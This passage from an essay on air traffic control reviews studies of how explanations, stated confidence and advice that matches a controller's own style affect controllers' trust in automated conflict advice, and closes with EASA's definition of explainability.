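There is better evidence that a stated confidence, such as "70%", helps calibration. Most people in the coloured-dot experiment learned to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI, but they saw the right answer every time. Controllers might have to trust the number for a long time before they could tell how accurate it was.

### Advice with reasons

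Controllers can check an alert more easily when it comes with a reason. If a conflict alert shows that the software expects an aircraft to climb to FL 380, a controller who has just stopped the climb at FL 340 knows at once that the alert is wrong, even if she doesn't know how often such alerts are wrong.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reasons help people in this way. The 193 participants, a mix of students and members of the public, chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. They had to consider travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, all of which could change with hazards such as thunderstorms. A computer aid recommended one vehicle. Its information and recommendation were correct 65% of the time for half of the participants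 and 90% of the time for the other half. When it was wrong, it had left out a hazard or miscalculated a hazard's effect.

A simpler display showed only the aid's final score for each vehicle. A fuller display also showed which hazards the aid had included and how much each had changed the score. With the fuller display, someone who saw a thunderstorm on the route could notice that it had been left out of the score.

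With the simpler display, people made worse use of correct recommendations when the aid was less reliable. With the fuller display, they used correct recommendations about equally well at both levels of reliability, and they decided faster, in 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18. But the fuller display did not help them catch wrong recommendations. When the aid was 90% reliable, people rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 67% with the simpler one. When the aid was less reliable, they rejected 76% with the fuller display. Gegoff and colleagues think people looked less carefully at the reasons when the aid was usually right, though the researchers did not track where people looked.

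The gain with correct recommendations is also a little hard to interpret, because the measure of success combines using advice with detecting faults. To succeed, a participant had to accept the right vehicle and correctly say whether the aid's information was accurate. Someone who accepted the right vehicle but wrongly suspected an error counted as a failure.

Average trust was higher for the more reliable aid (3.14 out of 5) than for the less reliable one (2.30), and was no different with the fuller display. The fuller display could still have improved calibration if people trusted good recommendations more and bad ones less, with no change in the average. But participants rated their trust only once, at the end. The experiment therefore provides evidence about appropriate reliance, but not about what people expected of each recommendation.

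The experiment also differed considerably from air traffic control. Nothing moved during a decision, and people had a minute for each one and learned the outcome immediately. Most importantly, the screen showed everything they needed to check the aid. A controller also has the information to spot when a tool is using the wrong cleared level, but not when it is using the wrong weight for a climbing aircraft. If the tool displayed "assumed mass: 65 tonnes", she would have no better figure to compare it with, so she would know what kind of error to expect but not whether this forecast contained one.

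### Reasons for conflict advice

The European project MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation) tested explanations with controllers. Bonelli, Borst and colleagues described the project in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* before the second of its two simulations had finished, and gave the participant numbers as 20 and 16. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the later results. Of the 34 controllers who took part, two were excluded because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

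Each controller supervised software that ran a simulated sector and advised a turn whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The advice came in three forms. The first was a line showing the new heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would bring the aircraft too close to another. The third added a text explaining the reason for the advice, including the software's target separation between the aircraft. Each controller saw every combination of the three forms, three kinds of advice and two conflicts, for a total of 18 runs.

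The researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice that came with more explanation. They found no overall effect, and where there were differences, controllers responded worse to the advice with more explanation, probably because the text made it easier to disagree. A controller who likes to keep aircraft eight miles apart may accept a suggested heading shown as a line on the screen, but change it once she reads that the software is aiming for 10.5 miles.

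To examine this, the researchers split the controllers by how close their usual distance was to the one the software aimed for in its mathematically optimised advice. With more explanation, controllers whose usual distance was close to the software's tended to respond as well or better, while the others tended to respond worse. In one of the Italian conflicts with the fullest explanation, the median change to the advised distance was zero in the first group and 2.6 miles in the second. This pattern calls for some caution because seven measures, four conflicts and three forms of advice allow 84 comparisons, of which about four would reach significance by chance. Eleven reached significance, including one in the opposite direction.

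MAHALO measured acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and similar responses. It did not vary how often the advice was right, so it cannot show whether explanation helped controllers tell good advice from bad. The Italian controllers could modify advice but not reject it outright. Even so, Westin and colleagues sensibly conclude that an explanation should help a controller decide whether a solution suits the situation, and that this may well lower acceptance. If it did, a project that measures success by acceptance would count the explanation as a failure.

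The controllers who watched Project Bluebird's agents used explanations in this way. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its next clearance. Procter and colleagues describe controllers noticing that the rule-based agent, Hawk, had marked an aircraft because another was catching up with it at 12 knots. At that rate, an aircraft ten miles behind would take 25 minutes to close to the five-mile minimum, and the controllers dismissed the risk as "basically nothing". They had learned from a single case, without waiting for an outcome, that the agent was over-cautious about slow catch-ups, and they could expect this fault to recur.

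The optimising agent, Falcon, also displayed its full plan for every aircraft. Controllers saw the benefit but found it a lot to interpret. The design for Agent Mallard deals with this by hiding most of the reasoning. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, controllers at work would see the planned paths, the points where the agent means to issue clearances, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions, and could call up the rationale. The designers have built prototypes but leave tests with controllers to later work.

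### When controllers want an explanation

It is doubtful that controllers would call up the rationale. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries. They asked each controller to imagine an AI that detects a conflict in a busy sector and proposes turning one aircraft and changing the level of the other. They then asked whether the controller would need an explanation in each of 11 situations.

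All eight participants wanted an explanation for writing a report afterwards, and seven wanted one for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one when they were trying to learn from the AI, or to understand why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. But seven did not need one when the advice matched their own assessment. Five did not need one when they doubted a system they had little experience with, and one of them argued that a controller who distrusts the AI will also distrust its explanation.

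These last two answers weaken the case that explanations will calibrate trust. Overtrust does the most harm when the controller and the tool make the same mistake, but then the advice matches her own assessment and she sees no need to ask why. Undertrust is worst when she has already dismissed the tool. If explanations appear only on request, controllers may not read them in the cases where they could do the most to correct trust.

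The controllers were a small group describing what they would want from a system none of them had used, so their comments are evidence about preferences. Fennedy and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which controllers preferred advice with no explanation, and another in which controllers complained that the factors used to explain predicted take-off delays had no operational relevance. Preferences also don't show whether a display helps. A controller might dislike a cluttered display that helped her catch errors, and the experts at the German Aerospace Center liked a map whose accuracy nobody had measured.

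The interviews are more useful as a guide to design. Controllers asked for a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant traffic, a way to see the outcome of accepting the advice, and a few keywords instead of full sentences. They wanted the details later, alongside a radar replay. Several of these requests would give controllers information they could check against what they already know. Reasons seem to have helped in the same way in the vehicle experiment.

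### Advice that matches the controller's own style

Controllers might also trust advice more if the software solved conflicts as they do, a match researchers call strategic conformance. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how the MUFASA project (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation) tested it. Sixteen experienced controllers first solved the same conflict four times without realizing it was repeated. In a later simulation, they received advice on that conflict that appeared to come from a computer but was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's contrasting solution, which was also safe.

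Controllers accepted advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster when it matched their own earlier solutions. Yet they still disagreed with such advice in 25% of cases. Doubt about reliability is only one possible reason for disagreeing with safe advice they had once chosen. They might also have been prejudiced against computers, misread the display, or solved the same conflict differently at different times.

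In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked into these possibilities with 14 Swedish controllers in 2015. The nine trainees among them used two versions of the display. They accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice in their own style and 12 of 18 in someone else's. They found one version much easier to understand, but it did not change how often they accepted the advice.

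The other five were experienced controllers, who were told that the advice came either from a controller or from automation. They accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, whatever the source or style. In questionnaires they rated the supposedly human solutions slightly safer, although the solutions were identical. Some also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The researchers suspect an "accept all" strategy. They had told participants beforehand that every piece of advice would solve the conflict, if not always in the best way, so accepting everything was reasonable and is weak evidence of how these controllers would treat a tool that can be wrong.

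The 14 controllers were only partly consistent. Ten solved the conflict the same way all four times, and all 14 did so at least three times, by at least one of four definitions, such as always passing behind the other aircraft. Three out of four is a weak standard, since choosing by coin toss between passing in front and behind would meet it 62.5% of the time. Westin's thesis concludes that controllers are consistent about broad strategy but not about details such as the exact heading, which makes it hard to say what advice in a controller's own style should contain.

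The MAHALO researchers also had too little data to train a stable model of each controller, so they derived the personal advice from patterns in each person's earlier solutions. In one conflict, the Swedish controllers agreed more with personal advice than with the group's average solution. In the other, they agreed more with personal advice than with optimised advice. In one of the Italian conflicts, controllers preferred the optimised advice to advice in their own style. The optimised advice used a target distance of about seven miles in Italy and 10.5 in Sweden, so the results for optimised advice are not directly comparable between the two countries.

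### Whether familiarity is a good reason to accept advice

There is a reasonable case for familiar advice. A conflict seldom has one correct solution, so the controller's preference is part of what makes advice suitable. She can check a familiar kind of plan more quickly than a strange one, and she is better prepared to continue from it if something changes. If controllers reject good advice only because it looks odd, a familiar style could reduce undertrust.

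Familiarity can make controllers more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is sound. Westin warns that conforming systems can influence trust independently of their performance and reliability. Bonelli and colleagues' scheme shows how easily familiarity can be confused with soundness. It describes advice that matches the controller as "doing the right thing" and advice that does not as "doing a strange thing", so it has no category for advice that is familiar but wrong.

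In a hypothetical example, a tool gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 90 are sound and 10 would lead to a conflict. Controllers are more willing to accept familiar advice of both kinds, and a trial could miss that this includes the advice that would lead to a conflict.

| Style of advice | Sound advice accepted | Unsound advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 63 of 90 | 2 of 10 |
| Familiar | 81 of 90 | 6 of 10 |

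A trial that used only sound advice would show acceptance rising from 70% to 90%, which would look like a success, but it would not show that controllers were also accepting three times as many unsound solutions as before. MUFASA could have detected the first effect but not the second, because both the controller's own solution and the colleague's were workable.

A tool that copies the controller's judgement also removes a check on it. Suppose a controller and a tool each judge 90% of clearances correctly and make their errors independently. They will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 81 of 82 cases, or nearly 99%. In the other 18% of cases they disagree, so the controller knows to look again. If the tool reproduces her judgement, they always agree and are right only 90% of the time. Agreement then gives her no further evidence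 that she is right, though it probably feels just as reassuring.

Westin and colleagues suggest in the 2015 study that a new tool could start by matching each controller's style, then gradually move towards better solutions once controllers trust it. This might reduce initial resistance to a good tool. But controllers would then be applying trust they had formed on one kind of advice to another, as they do after a software update changes where a tool makes its errors. They would need to know when the advice was changing and how reliable the new advice was.

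A proper test would give controllers both sound and unsound advice, include familiar and unfamiliar examples of each, and tell them that some of the advice was wrong. If familiarity improved calibration, controllers would accept more of the sound advice without accepting more of the unsound. My example assumes the opposite, and experiments with controllers have not settled which is true.

### How Europe's regulator defines explainability

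The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats explanation as one of the building blocks of trustworthy AI. Its definition of explainability, quoted by Fennedy and colleagues, is the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how an AI application produces its results. EASA distinguishes operational explainability, for users such as controllers, from development explainability, for designers and auditors. An explanation that satisfies an auditor may be useless to a controller, who has much less time to study it.

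The definition by itself does not oblige a supplier to explain a forecast, state its reliability, train controllers to judge it or monitor how they use it. Nor does it specify how to test whether an explanation has worked. The word "reliable" describes the explanation, and an accurate explanation can accompany a bad forecast. For example, an explanation may correctly state that the software assumed a typical aircraft weight when the aircraft is unusually heavy.

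Controllers told Fennedy and colleagues that they wanted a few words during live traffic and fuller detail afterwards, which fits the definition's requirement for suitable timing. But a display could meet every part of the definition without calibrating anyone's trust. In the vehicle experiment, the fuller display gave people relevant information that they could use quickly, and they still accepted about a third of the more reliable aid's wrong recommendations. A regulator concerned with calibration would have to ask suppliers for acceptance rates measured with working controllers, separately for correct and incorrect advice.
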